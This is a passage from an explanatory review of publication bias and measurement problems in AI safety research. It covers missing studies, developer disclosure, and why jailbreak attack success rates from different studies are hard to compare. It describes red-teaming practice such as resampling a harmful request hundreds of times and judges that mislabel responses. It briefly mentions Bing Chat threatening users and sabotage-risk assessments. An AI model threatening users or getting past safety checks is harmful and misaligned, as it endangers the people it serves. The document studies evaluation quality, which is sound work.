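More studies can make a vote count less reliable. McKenzie and Brennan cite a proof that, unless the studies are large and the effects at least moderate, the chance that a vote count detects a real effect tends towards zero as studies accumulate. If a typical study has a 40% chance of reaching significance, the share of significant results will settle near 40%, and a majority rule will become increasingly likely to reject the measure.

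Reviewers can instead count only the direction of each result, ignoring significance. McKenzie and Brennan accept this as a fallback when papers report too little information for a better method. In the example, eight studies found a fall in attack success, two found no change and none found a rise. If the measure did nothing, all eight changes would be very unlikely to go in the same direction (the two-sided probability is 2 × 0.5⁸, or 0.8%), so this is good evidence of some effect. The count doesn't measure the size of the effect, though, because a fall of 5 points counts as much as a fall of 45.

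No counting rule corrects for selection. A reviewer who saw only successful defences would report four votes in favour and none against. Mai and colleagues counted how many results went in each direction because the studies they reviewed used such different baselines. They acknowledge that their percentages overstate the benefit of the methods, since researchers choose their own baselines and are more likely to report positive results.

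### Trying to detect missing studies

The best-known way to look for gaps in a set of studies is the funnel plot, a chart with one dot per study. The horizontal axis shows the effect and the vertical axis shows the standard error, with the most precise studies at the top. Small studies scatter widely because chance affects them more, so a complete set of studies of a single effect should look like an upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one of the bottom corners will be empty.

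An empty corner in a funnel plot can have causes other than publication bias. Sterne, Sutton and colleagues, in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses*, list poor methods in small studies, real differences in effect between small and large studies, artefacts of the chosen statistic, and chance. In one of their examples, small trials had found that magnesium injections after a heart attack saved lives, but a very large trial, ISIS-4, then found no benefit. The funnel plot was clearly lopsided, but many of the favourable small trials were not statistically significant, so a preference for publishing significant results could not fully explain the pattern. Other plausible explanations were weak methods in the small trials and improvements in ordinary care by the time of ISIS-4.

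A lopsided red-teaming literature would be at least as hard to interpret. Small studies may use skilled people who write each attack by hand, while large ones run thousands of automated prompts. The small studies could therefore find higher attack success even if every study were available.

Small-study tests replace the reader's eye with a calculation. A common version fits a straight line to the studies, giving more weight to the precise ones:

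effect = a + b × standard error

If b differs from zero by more than chance would explain, effects depend on study size. The test detects this dependence but can't identify its cause. A reviewer who treats it as a sign of missing studies must assume that effects would otherwise be unrelated to study size. Sterne and colleagues advise against such tests with fewer than ten studies, or when the standard errors are all similar. Both conditions are likely to be a problem in AI safety, because few measures have ten comparable studies, and teams that use the same benchmark send the same number of prompts, so their dots would lie almost on a horizontal line. Inspecting the plot by eye doesn't solve the problem. *Quantifying the risk of error when interpreting funnel plots* reports simulations in which, with ten or fewer studies, even the greatest possible asymmetry on one of its measures was not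 enough to rule out chance.

These methods also need standard errors, which AI papers often lack. In Mai and colleagues' review, 75% of the reports with experiments included no repeated runs or measure of variation between runs. A reviewer can sometimes calculate a rough figure. If an attack succeeded in 30 of 200 attempts, the standard error of that rate is √(0.15 × 0.85/200), or about 2.5 percentage points. But this assumes that the attempts were independent, and it leaves out the variation from training, since repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed would produce a somewhat different model. When standard errors are unavailable, McKenzie and Brennan suggest reporting the median and the range. For the ten studies, the median is 17.5 points and the range is 0 to 45.

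Attack success rates near 0 or 1 cause a subtler problem, and good defences produce rates near 0. Suppose that attacks succeed in 50 of 100 attempts without a measure. One study tests a measure that does nothing, and another tests one that cuts successes to 2 in 100 attempts. If the reviewer measures the effect in percentage points, the standard errors are 7.1 for the useless measure and 5.2 for the effective one, so the large effect looks more precise.

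Many meta-analysts prefer the logarithm of the odds ratio, which compares the ratio of successes to failures with and without the measure. On that scale the standard errors are 0.28 and 0.74, and the large effect looks much less precise. The same data therefore look skewed in opposite directions on the two scales, even though no studies are missing. Sterne and colleagues recommend modified tests for odds ratios that avoid the worst of this problem, but substantial variation between studies can still produce false alarms. If no attacks succeed, analysts have to add an arbitrary small number to calculate the odds ratio in the ordinary way.

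Selection models are used to estimate the missing part directly. *Selection models with monotone weight functions in meta analysis* (2011) explains that they combine the distribution of results there would be without selection with a weight function that describes how selection changes it. The weight function corresponds to p(Y) in the formula above. In a simple version, significant results are always published and others are published with an unknown probability, which the model estimates along with the average effect. The Copas model, described in *Testing for publication bias in meta-analysis under Copas selection model* (2020), links publication to both a study's estimate and its precision.

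A selection model's answer depends heavily on whether both of its components are right. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) tests one on simulated studies from which half of the nonsignificant results had been removed. The model did well when its assumptions roughly held. In another simulation, where the effects did not follow the distribution the model assumed, the missing studies had inflated the average effect to 0.13 on a standardised scale. The model estimated selection in the wrong direction and adjusted the figure to 0.17, further from the truth.

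These models are hard to apply to AI safety because both very large and very small effects can make a good paper. A model in which the chance of publication only rises with the strength of the evidence for a measure would therefore be wrong. Funnel plots have the same weakness. Sterne and colleagues note that a plot can look symmetrical despite publication bias if the published findings point in different directions and the unpublished ones show no clear effect either way.

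Page and colleagues conclude that reviewers should use selection models only as sensitivity analyses, which show how much a conclusion would change under different assumptions about what is missing. *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (2025) takes this approach and notes that sensitivity analysis can handle small sets of studies. The reviewer who found an average fall of 37.5 points in four studies could do a very crude version with simple arithmetic, by assuming that four more studies found no effect and went unpublished. The average would drop to 18.75. This doesn't show that the four unpublished studies exist, but it shows readers how few missing studies it would take to halve the estimate.

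### When one working attack is enough

People who work in security may feel that much of this is irrelevant, because a single working attack refutes a claim that a system is safe, even if researchers publish only their successful attacks.

One genuine counterexample disproves a universal claim such as "no attack succeeds", however selectively someone searched for it. The reviewer only has to check that the attack worked on the system and under the conditions that the claim covers. Selection can still do harm, because a reviewer who sees only successful defences may find no counterexample and wrongly conclude that none exists.

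A stronger version of the objection is that if attackers can find and share the best attack, the defender should care about the worst case rather than the average over all attacks. I think this is often right for a determined attacker who wants one dangerous answer. Even then, the defender will want to know how much skill and time the attack takes. Published successes are a poor guide to that, because researchers who tried for weeks and failed are less likely to publish.

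Most decisions about money and effort depend on how much a measure helps, and a single working attack is almost no evidence of that. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 harmful requests a day of the kinds tested in the ten studies, and half of them succeed without the measure. A developer who believed the review of successful defences would expect 125 to succeed each day with the measure in place. A developer who believed the review of successful attacks would expect about 460 and might not bother to install it. The estimate from the full set of studies is 300.

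## What is known about missing and selectively reported results in AI safety research?

Some of the best evidence on unpublished studies comes from the files of drug regulators. A company that wants to sell a medicine in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application, and state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. It later submits the results and raw data, and the FDA's statisticians run their own analyses.

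### Antidepressants in the journals and in the regulator's files

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) searched medical journals for articles on 74 trials from the FDA's files. The trials covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients. When they found no article about a trial, they asked the drug's manufacturer.

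| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's judgement | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. Eleven articles conflicted with the FDA's judgement. In each of the trials they described, the drug had shown no significant benefit on the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance. Nine of the articles omitted that result, and the other two gave more prominence to a favourable one.

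The articles also overstated the drugs' benefit by about a third. Turner and colleagues measured the benefit as the difference between the drug and placebo groups' average results, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread between patients). The average effect was 0.41 in the articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data. For the published trials alone, the FDA's data give 0.37, so roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 gap came from leaving out unpublished trials. The other 0.04 came from the way researchers wrote up the published ones, so recovering every missing trial would not have corrected it.

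The drugs still did better than placebo in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They also studied only drugs the FDA had approved, so their figures don't cover antidepressants that failed altogether.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* follows 105 trials, including the same 74. The FDA judged 52 of them negative or questionable, and journals published 25 of those. Ten of the 25 articles reported positive results, and another five had abstracts that concluded the treatment worked. Someone reading only the abstracts would therefore have recognised just ten of the 52 trials as disappointing.

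Reporting seems better for more recent trials. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update with the same main title, examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs (the 2008 paper's own count, 3 of 36, gives 8%). They overstated the average effect by 0.05, down from 0.10. In the meantime, journals and the US government had introduced requirements to register trials and report their results, which may well have helped. But the newer trials were also about three times as large, and four drugs are too few to separate these possible causes.

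Readers can still be badly misled, as with vilazodone, one of those four drugs. The journals contained two trials of it, both positive. The FDA's files contained seven, and the other five were negative.

### What alignment papers disclose

AI safety has no register like the FDA's, so nobody can calculate the field's equivalents of the 94% and 51% figures. The available evidence is less direct, and most of it concerns how easily results could go missing rather than how many have.

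*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) checked what published alignment papers disclose. Alignment research tries to make the goals and behaviour of AI systems compatible with human values. Navaie registered a plan for two coders to code at least 30 papers on five yes-or-no markers, and has reported a pilot of ten papers. Four are about training from human ratings of a model's responses, three about red-teaming and safety testing, two about the internal workings of models, and one about robustness.

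| Marker | Papers that met it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 16.8% to 68.7% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 1.8% to 40.4% |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 of 10 | 0% to 27.8% |
| Discusses residual risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 59.6% to 98.2% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 1.8% to 40.4% |

Navaie considers the zero the most informative result. None of the ten papers cites an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. The upper limit of 27.8% comes from Wilson's formula for a proportion, which for zero successes in n papers reduces to

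z² / (n + z²) = 3.84 / (10 + 3.84) ≈ 27.8%

where z is 1.96, the usual value for a 95% interval. Navaie argues that even this upper limit is enough to establish that independent verification "cannot be common" in the field. That is too strong for a pilot of this kind. The interval allows for the luck of the draw if the ten papers are a random sample, but it makes no allowance for coding mistakes, and Navaie was the only coder. Navaie also uses the result to support a rule in a code of conduct that the same paper proposes.

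The marker also can't capture replications done after a paper is published, which is when other teams usually do them. The count of zero therefore suggests only that authors seldom arrange an outside check before they publish. To learn whether anyone checked the claims later, a researcher would have to search the work published after each paper.

Nine papers missed the marker for complete reporting. A team may have reported everything it found without making that clear, so this is not a count of teams that hid unfavourable results. Navaie calls the markers conservative proxies and treats the figures as indicative until the larger study is finished.

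Nine of the ten papers discuss residual risk. Navaie credits the field for this but notes that any substantive discussion of limitations was enough to qualify. The 40% figure for worst-case results depends on the mix of topics, because all four papers on red-teaming and robustness reported them and none of the other six did. A sample with more red-teaming papers would have produced a higher figure.

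### What developers publish about their own models

Many of the most relevant results never pass through a journal or conference, because developers test their own models and decide what to publish. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared what developers reported with what outsiders found. They collected 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. They scored how much detail each gave on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

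A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64.

Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found their material. They scored developers' reports on every topic and gave a zero for any topic a report didn't mention. They found third-party work by searching for evaluations of each topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers, so outsiders who had evaluated nothing would not have appeared. The comparison supports the claim that readers can learn more from outside evaluations where these exist, but it doesn't show that outsiders would report three times as much if they had to issue a document with every model.

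The decline in reporting over time is harder to dismiss. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for the four models in the sample from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.27 for the 22 models from the second quarter of 2025. The sample changed between those dates, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta, for instance, reported detailed bias evaluations for its OPT model and the first two Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release.

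The team also interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers, some of whom described selective reporting. One said of environmental costs that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and that the company downplayed it. Others gave less suspicious reasons, such as staff shortages and a lack of good methods for measuring some impacts. Ten interviews can't show which reason is more common, but they do show that developers may leave results out of a report to protect their reputation.

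Reuel and colleagues measured whether developers reported an evaluation, not whether the evaluation was sound or its result unfavourable. Their subject is also related to AI safety research but distinct from it. They left out joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute because these dealt with dangers such as biological weapons. Of the topics they covered, sensitive content, which includes hate speech, is the closest to safety fine-tuning, and developers and outsiders reported on it most consistently. Reporting on refusal training may therefore be better than the overall average suggests.

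*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers more dangerous capabilities and tests that outsiders carry out for developers. It describes public reporting on these tests, as of the end of 2025, as "sparse and inconsistent". The main source is usually the system card, a document that a developer publishes about a model's behaviour and risks. Some system cards mention outside testers without naming them or explaining what they did. The contracts are usually confidential, and developers can influence a test's timing and scope and whether the results are published. Readers can therefore seldom tell "whether negative findings were softened or withheld".

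This is an informed description rather than a count. Where Brundage and colleagues found no published source, they relied on their own experience. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and could benefit from demand for audits. They also give examples of better practice. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publicly reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

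Some results are missing because nobody wrote them down. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote legal guidance that warns companies against recording product dangers in emails, since an opposing lawyer could use them in court. A register of studies would not include concerns that engineers raised only in conversation. Casper and colleagues also complain that Microsoft never published an account of the decisions that led its Bing Chat assistant to threaten users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem, but without that account other developers could learn little from it.

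### Good reasons to withhold a result

Developers sometimes have good reasons to say less, since a full report of a successful attack could help others repeat it. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They expect companies to publish less about some safeguards as criminals and governments misuse AI more.

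A developer can often publish the outcome of a test while keeping the method secret. For example, it could report that testers got past a filter in 12 of 40 attempts without publishing the prompts they used. A reviewer could then count the failure but not check it. In some cases even the number is sensitive, because attackers could use it to choose which system to try first.

Brundage and colleagues accept that security justifies some omissions, but they think it explains far from all of the gaps they see. It's hard to see, for example, how naming a company's outside testers would help an attacker. They propose letting independent auditors read the full version and confirm that the cuts are reasonable. Without such a check, outsiders can't tell whether a company withheld a result for safety or out of embarrassment, and a reviewer should not assume either.

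### Company ties

Company employees also write a good deal of the published research, including papers at academic conferences. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models. They classified authors' affiliations as industry or non-industry by institution name, and found that 27.65% of the papers had at least one author with a company affiliation. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 until 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Only 2.68% of the papers came from company authors alone, so most of the papers with company authors were collaborations with universities.

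Casper and colleagues define a conflict of interest as an interest that could interfere with a researcher's sound judgement, so an affiliation creates one. They add that having such an interest does not imply acting on it. Their count leaves out researchers who hold company grants or used to work for a company. They cite another study in which a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money from one.

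Medicine provides grounds for concern. Bosten and Kleinberg cite evidence that trials sponsored by drug companies tend to favour those companies. They also cite an analysis of nutrition research in which the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were about seven times as high in studies funded entirely by industry as in studies with no industry funding. The researchers in those cases compared conclusions with funding, whereas Bosten and Kleinberg counted affiliations without comparing findings, and most of the papers they counted are not about safety.

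Affiliation counts therefore show an opportunity for bias, but not whether the findings are biased. Citation counts have the same limitation. If company papers are cited more often, reviewers who search by following references will find them more easily, but the papers may be cited more because they are useful or because the company released a popular model. To detect bias, someone would have to compare company and independent tests of the same safety measure on the same models and see whether the results differed in the company's favour.

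In the meantime, disclosing conflicts of interest would at least help readers see which results to check more closely. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, did not require authors to do so. They suggest adding a statement or a checkbox to the submission form.

### Regulating on an incomplete record

An incomplete research record makes it harder for governments to decide how much evidence to require before regulating AI. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before they adopt "highly committal" policies.

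Casper and colleagues think that a government that waits for strong evidence before regulating AI can give companies a reason not to produce it. The companies that would be regulated hold much of the information about AI risks and produce much of the research. Casper and colleagues compare this with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which promoted doubtful science and then called for more research before anyone acted. They also argue that some harms are difficult to study in a laboratory, and that a long run without accidents can be falsely reassuring. The space shuttle, for example, had flown safely for years before Challenger exploded in 1986.

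Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring nutrition labels is procedural. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents would produce the missing evidence.

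The people Casper and colleagues criticise also have a serious case, even in the short quotations given. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wants policymakers to establish the marginal risk first, which is the danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems. If a chatbot repeats instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, restricting the chatbot will prevent little harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to basing policy on estimated probabilities of catastrophe from very advanced AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimates against. Strict rules are costly and can be hard to reverse, so a mistaken estimate may do lasting damage.

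If researchers selectively publish successful attacks, the published record could exaggerate a danger and lead a government to require the wrong safeguard. An incomplete record is therefore not automatically a reason for stricter regulation.

Casper and colleagues reply that calls for evidence are often too vague to act on. Bommasani and his co-authors set four milestones: a classification of risks, research on marginal risk, a classification of possible policies, and a plan that matches policies to conditions. Casper and colleagues say existing reports arguably meet some of these already, so nobody could tell when the demand for evidence had been satisfied. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but carrying out the fourth milestone precisely could solve the problem. A government that had announced in advance which findings would trigger which rules could not keep raising the standard.

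They also report that five of the article's seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that it did not disclose. The article was later updated with a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Readers should have known this from the start. As in research papers, such ties are a reason to examine the argument more closely, but they don't make it wrong.

The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors apply their high standard only to highly committal policies, and they too call for a registry, incident reporting and an investigation of transparency requirements. Both sides could probably accept a rule requiring developers to register their largest models. They are more likely to disagree about expensive process rules, such as compulsory risk assessments by independent testers.

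Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork from registration "practically negligible" and say the leading developers have already promised to carry out several of the more demanding measures. Small companies have made no such promises, so this is less reassuring for them. Reuel and colleagues, who also want governments to require more disclosure, warn that reporting duties could burden smaller developers most unless they receive support.

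A statement that nobody has found evidence of a harm deserves more weight from policymakers if independent testers had enough access to find the harm and were free to report it. Casper and colleagues checked the rules of six countries and the European Union in February 2025. None fully required independent risk assessments of the most advanced systems, and only China, South Korea and the EU required them in part.

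## When can results from different studies be compared or pooled?

Even if developers published every test they ran, reviewers could not compare the attack success rates (ASRs) directly. Suppose a new attack has an ASR of 65% in one paper and an older attack has an ASR of 40% in another. The new attack may still be no better. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons often rest on numbers that measure different things, or that measure the right thing badly.

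Results from different studies can be meaningfully compared if two conditions hold. First, the studies must have comparable estimands. An estimand is the exact quantity that researchers are trying to estimate, such as the chance that a model complies with a randomly chosen harmful request on the first try. Second, the numbers must be valid measurements of those estimands. A drug trial would fail the first condition if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. It would fail the second if the hospitals overlooked more deaths in one group than in the other. Recruiting more patients would solve neither problem, because a larger sample reduces only chance error.

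### One try or the best of 392

Studies of attacks differ in how many tries they allow for each request. If every try has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that K tries all fail is (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. Two teams could therefore test the same model with the same requests, make no mistakes, and report success rates of 1% and 98% because one tried each request once and the other tried each 392 times.

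In a 2023 paper, Huang and colleagues compared their own attack with a rival on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. They reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for their attack and 31% for the rival, and concluded that theirs was more effective. But they drew 392 responses to each request for their own attack and judged the most promising one, while they drew only one response for the rival. Their attack may still be better, but this comparison can't show that because the two figures estimate different quantities.

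Repeating a request can greatly raise the chance that a model complies at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another paper, in which Llama 2 7B Chat had complied with 31% of them on the first try. When they sent each request 50 times without any attack, at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attacks in the original paper, which also had about 50 tries, reached 88%. The team used a different judge and made the model's responses more random, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of an attack's apparent effectiveness comes from repetition.

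The number of tries also changes how effective a safety measure appears. Suppose that a measure lowers the chance of success per try from 10% to 1% for every request. With one try, the ASR falls by 9 percentage points. With ten tries, it falls from 65.1% to 9.6%, or about 56 points. With 392 tries, it falls from nearly 100% to 98%, or about 2 points. A reviewer who found these three results in three papers might conclude that the measure works much better in some settings than in others, even though its effect per try was the same in all three.

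Reviewers usually can't use the formula to convert one kind of rate into the other, because requests differ in difficulty. For example, two models could each have an ASR of 20% on one try, where the first has a 20% chance of complying with any request on each try, and the second always complies with a fifth of the requests and never with the rest. After 49 tries, the first model's ASR would be nearly 100% and the second's would still be 20%. The conversion requires the results for each request and each try, which papers rarely include.

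Changing the number of tries allowed can even reverse a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared two attacks on a small open model. Under the original settings, the first attack could use up to 25 responses per request and the second only one, and the first led by 32 points. When both could use up to five, the first trailed by 50 points. The team also changed how the first attack organised its tries, so it's unclear how much of the reversal came from the new limits.

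The table describes some of the quantities that researchers report as an ASR, based on a longer list by Chouldechova and colleagues.

| What counts as a success | What the ASR estimates |
|---|---|
| The only response to a request is harmful | The chance of success on a single try |
| At least one of K responses is harmful | The chance of success within K tries |
| At least one attack from a set works on the request | The chance of success for someone who tries the whole set |
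| The single best attack in the set works on a new request | How well that attack works on requests its designers did not use |
| The single best attack in the set works on a request used to develop it | How well that attack works on familiar requests, which will usually be a more flattering figure |

Readers can't rely on the names to tell which measure a paper used, because different papers use "Top-1" for different rows of this table. Many papers never define their ASR precisely, and their published code often leaves out the calculation.

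Which of these estimands is appropriate depends on the question. A determined attacker can ask the same question 392 times, so a defender worried about such attackers should use the high figure. Someone estimating how often ordinary users will see harmful answers should use the rate for a single try. Reviewers need to choose the estimand that fits their question before they collect results, then exclude studies of other estimands from the comparison.

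Even a precisely defined attack success rate (ASR) usually describes only one configuration of an attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an attack on Claude 2 whose success rate rose from 24% to 74% when its designers changed one setting. The paper recommends reporting how success varies across configurations. This would also let a reviewer see whether each of two studies had tested an attack in its strongest or weakest configuration.

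### How judge errors shift a result

Even when two studies have the same estimand, their numbers can be misleading if the judge makes mistakes. Let a be the true attack success rate. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. Let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of failures that the judge counts as successes.

Of all responses, a share a are real successes, and the judge counts TPR × a of them. The remaining 1 − a are failures, and the judge wrongly counts FPR × (1 − a). Adding the two gives the rate that a study will report on average:

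expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look safer. In their example, both systems have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. It makes different kinds of mistakes on them, though. The figures they give imply these error rates:

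| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate a | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Share judged correctly | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

A reader would see a 14-point gap between two equally vulnerable systems. If a paper reported only the judge's overall accuracy, the reader would have no warning of this.

If researchers know both error rates, they can rearrange the formula and recover the true rate:

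a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system B, the formula gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5. Using it requires people to label a separate sample of responses from each system, which few jailbreak studies do.

Judge errors can also make a real improvement look smaller. If the judge's error rates are the same with and without a safety measure, the measured change is the true change multiplied by TPR − FPR. With the judge for system B, a true fall of 40 points would be measured as 24. When a defence is very good, false positives can make up most of the measured ASR. For example, if the true ASR is 1%, the TPR is 0.9 and the FPR is 0.05, the expected measured ASR is about 5.9%, and more than four-fifths of the apparent successes are false positives.

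False alarms accumulate over repeated tries just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals, independently each time, and a model refuses all 392 times, there is a 98% chance that at least one refusal will be counted as a success. So a study that counts the best of many responses needs a much more accurate judge than a study that scores only one response.

There is good evidence that judges' errors depend on what they are judging. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a paper on attacks against several commercial models in which the judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same paper, which of two models appeared safer depended on the judge. A judge based on fixed rules gave Claude Haiku a lower ASR than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24% versus 40%), while a judge based on ChatGPT gave it a higher one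 (64% versus 36%).

Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger gap. They judged one family of attacks by checking whether the response lacked certain refusal phrases, and got an ASR of 96.0%. When a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were, the ASR was 2.7%. Of the 50 responses the team examined, 31 only restated the request, which avoids the refusal phrases without helping anyone. The team had no human labels for the full set, so neither figure is established as the true rate. Treating one type of judge as too lenient would not have fixed the problem, because on a different attack a third judge found no successes where the language model found 37%.

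A judge may also refuse to grade a response. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the language model used as a judge refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly ones where the attack had worked. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 9 points per defence, but hardly at all for the most effective defence, which blocked nearly everything before it reached the judge. That defence's advantage over the others would then have looked smaller than it was.

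Finally, the requests may be a poor sample of harmful requests. The 160 requests mentioned above include a question about how adult websites charge their subscribers, which no company's policy forbids a model from answering. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy and concluded that complying with only one would clearly break it, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high ASR on such requests is weak evidence about safety, even with a perfect judge.

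### Eight judges, one set of responses

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) examined how red-teaming papers define success and measured how much the choice of judge matters. In June 2025 they searched the ACL Anthology, the ACM Digital Library and four large AI conferences for papers on red-teaming that also mentioned a framework, taxonomy or guideline, and found 433. Two authors independently screened the abstracts and kept 99 papers. After reading the full texts, they kept 76 of those for review.

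Of the 76 papers, 66 reported an ASR, but 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Another 23 adopted a definition from earlier work, and 18 left the definition to the judging model. Some papers did more than one of these. In many papers, then, what counted as harmful depended on an existing dataset, classifier or prompt.

The team next ran two attacks on two Meta models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, using 520 harmful requests for each attack on each model. They gave the 2,080 responses to eight judges of the kinds used in the papers. One judge looked for refusal phrases, three were classifiers trained by other developers, and four were versions of GPT-4o with different instructions. The first author also labelled the 1,040 responses to the weaker attack by hand and counted 48 successes.

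| Judge | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | Labelled successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
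| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The rates run from 1.9% to 7.7%, and both extremes come from the same 520 Llama 3 responses. Llama 3 appears safer than Llama 2 under the HarmBench classifier but less safe under OpenAI Moderation. The human labels show little difference between the two models. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the OpenAI Moderation result remained statistically significant.

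The two judges made different errors. Most of the Llama 3 successes that the HarmBench classifier missed were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation has no misinformation category, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs because it receives only the response, not the request.

A judge's attack success rate (ASR) can also be about right by accident. GPT-4o, given a scale but no criteria, missed 16 successful attacks, a third of the total, but also counted 16 failed attacks as successes, so its ASR exactly matched the annotator's. Similar rates are therefore weak evidence that two judges agree about individual responses. The ASR also depends on the scoring rule, and for the same judge it drops from 4.6% to 1.3% if only the highest score on the scale counts as harmful.

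Judges disagree partly because they define harm differently. In response to one request for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates. Two classifiers flagged it for violence, while two other judges treated it as parody. A judge that checks whether the model followed the instruction will often disagree with one that checks whether the answer could hurt anybody. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. Two models both "fulfilled" a request for insults, but a tool that rates toxicity from 0 to 1 scored one answer 0.04 and the other 0.90.

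The search by Wan and colleagues left out preprints, company reports and papers that study jailbreaks without mentioning red-teaming, so their counts describe 76 papers, not the whole field. Only one author coded each paper, though two authors then checked the codes together. The experiment used English requests from one dataset and two small models that were already old. The team also omitted part of the official instructions from their Llama Guard 3 prompt, which may have affected that model's results.

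The human labels come from a single annotator, who wrote the labelling rules after a trial run and could not check every factual claim in the responses. Another annotator might have labelled some responses differently, which would change the last two columns of the table. The range from 1.9% to 7.7% doesn't depend on the human labels.

Some comparisons are still sound despite these results. All eight judges scored the second attack as more successful than the first, by between 58 and 91 points. A difference that large will hold whichever judge is used, but differences of a few points, which papers often use to rank models, may not.

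### Running the same experiment again

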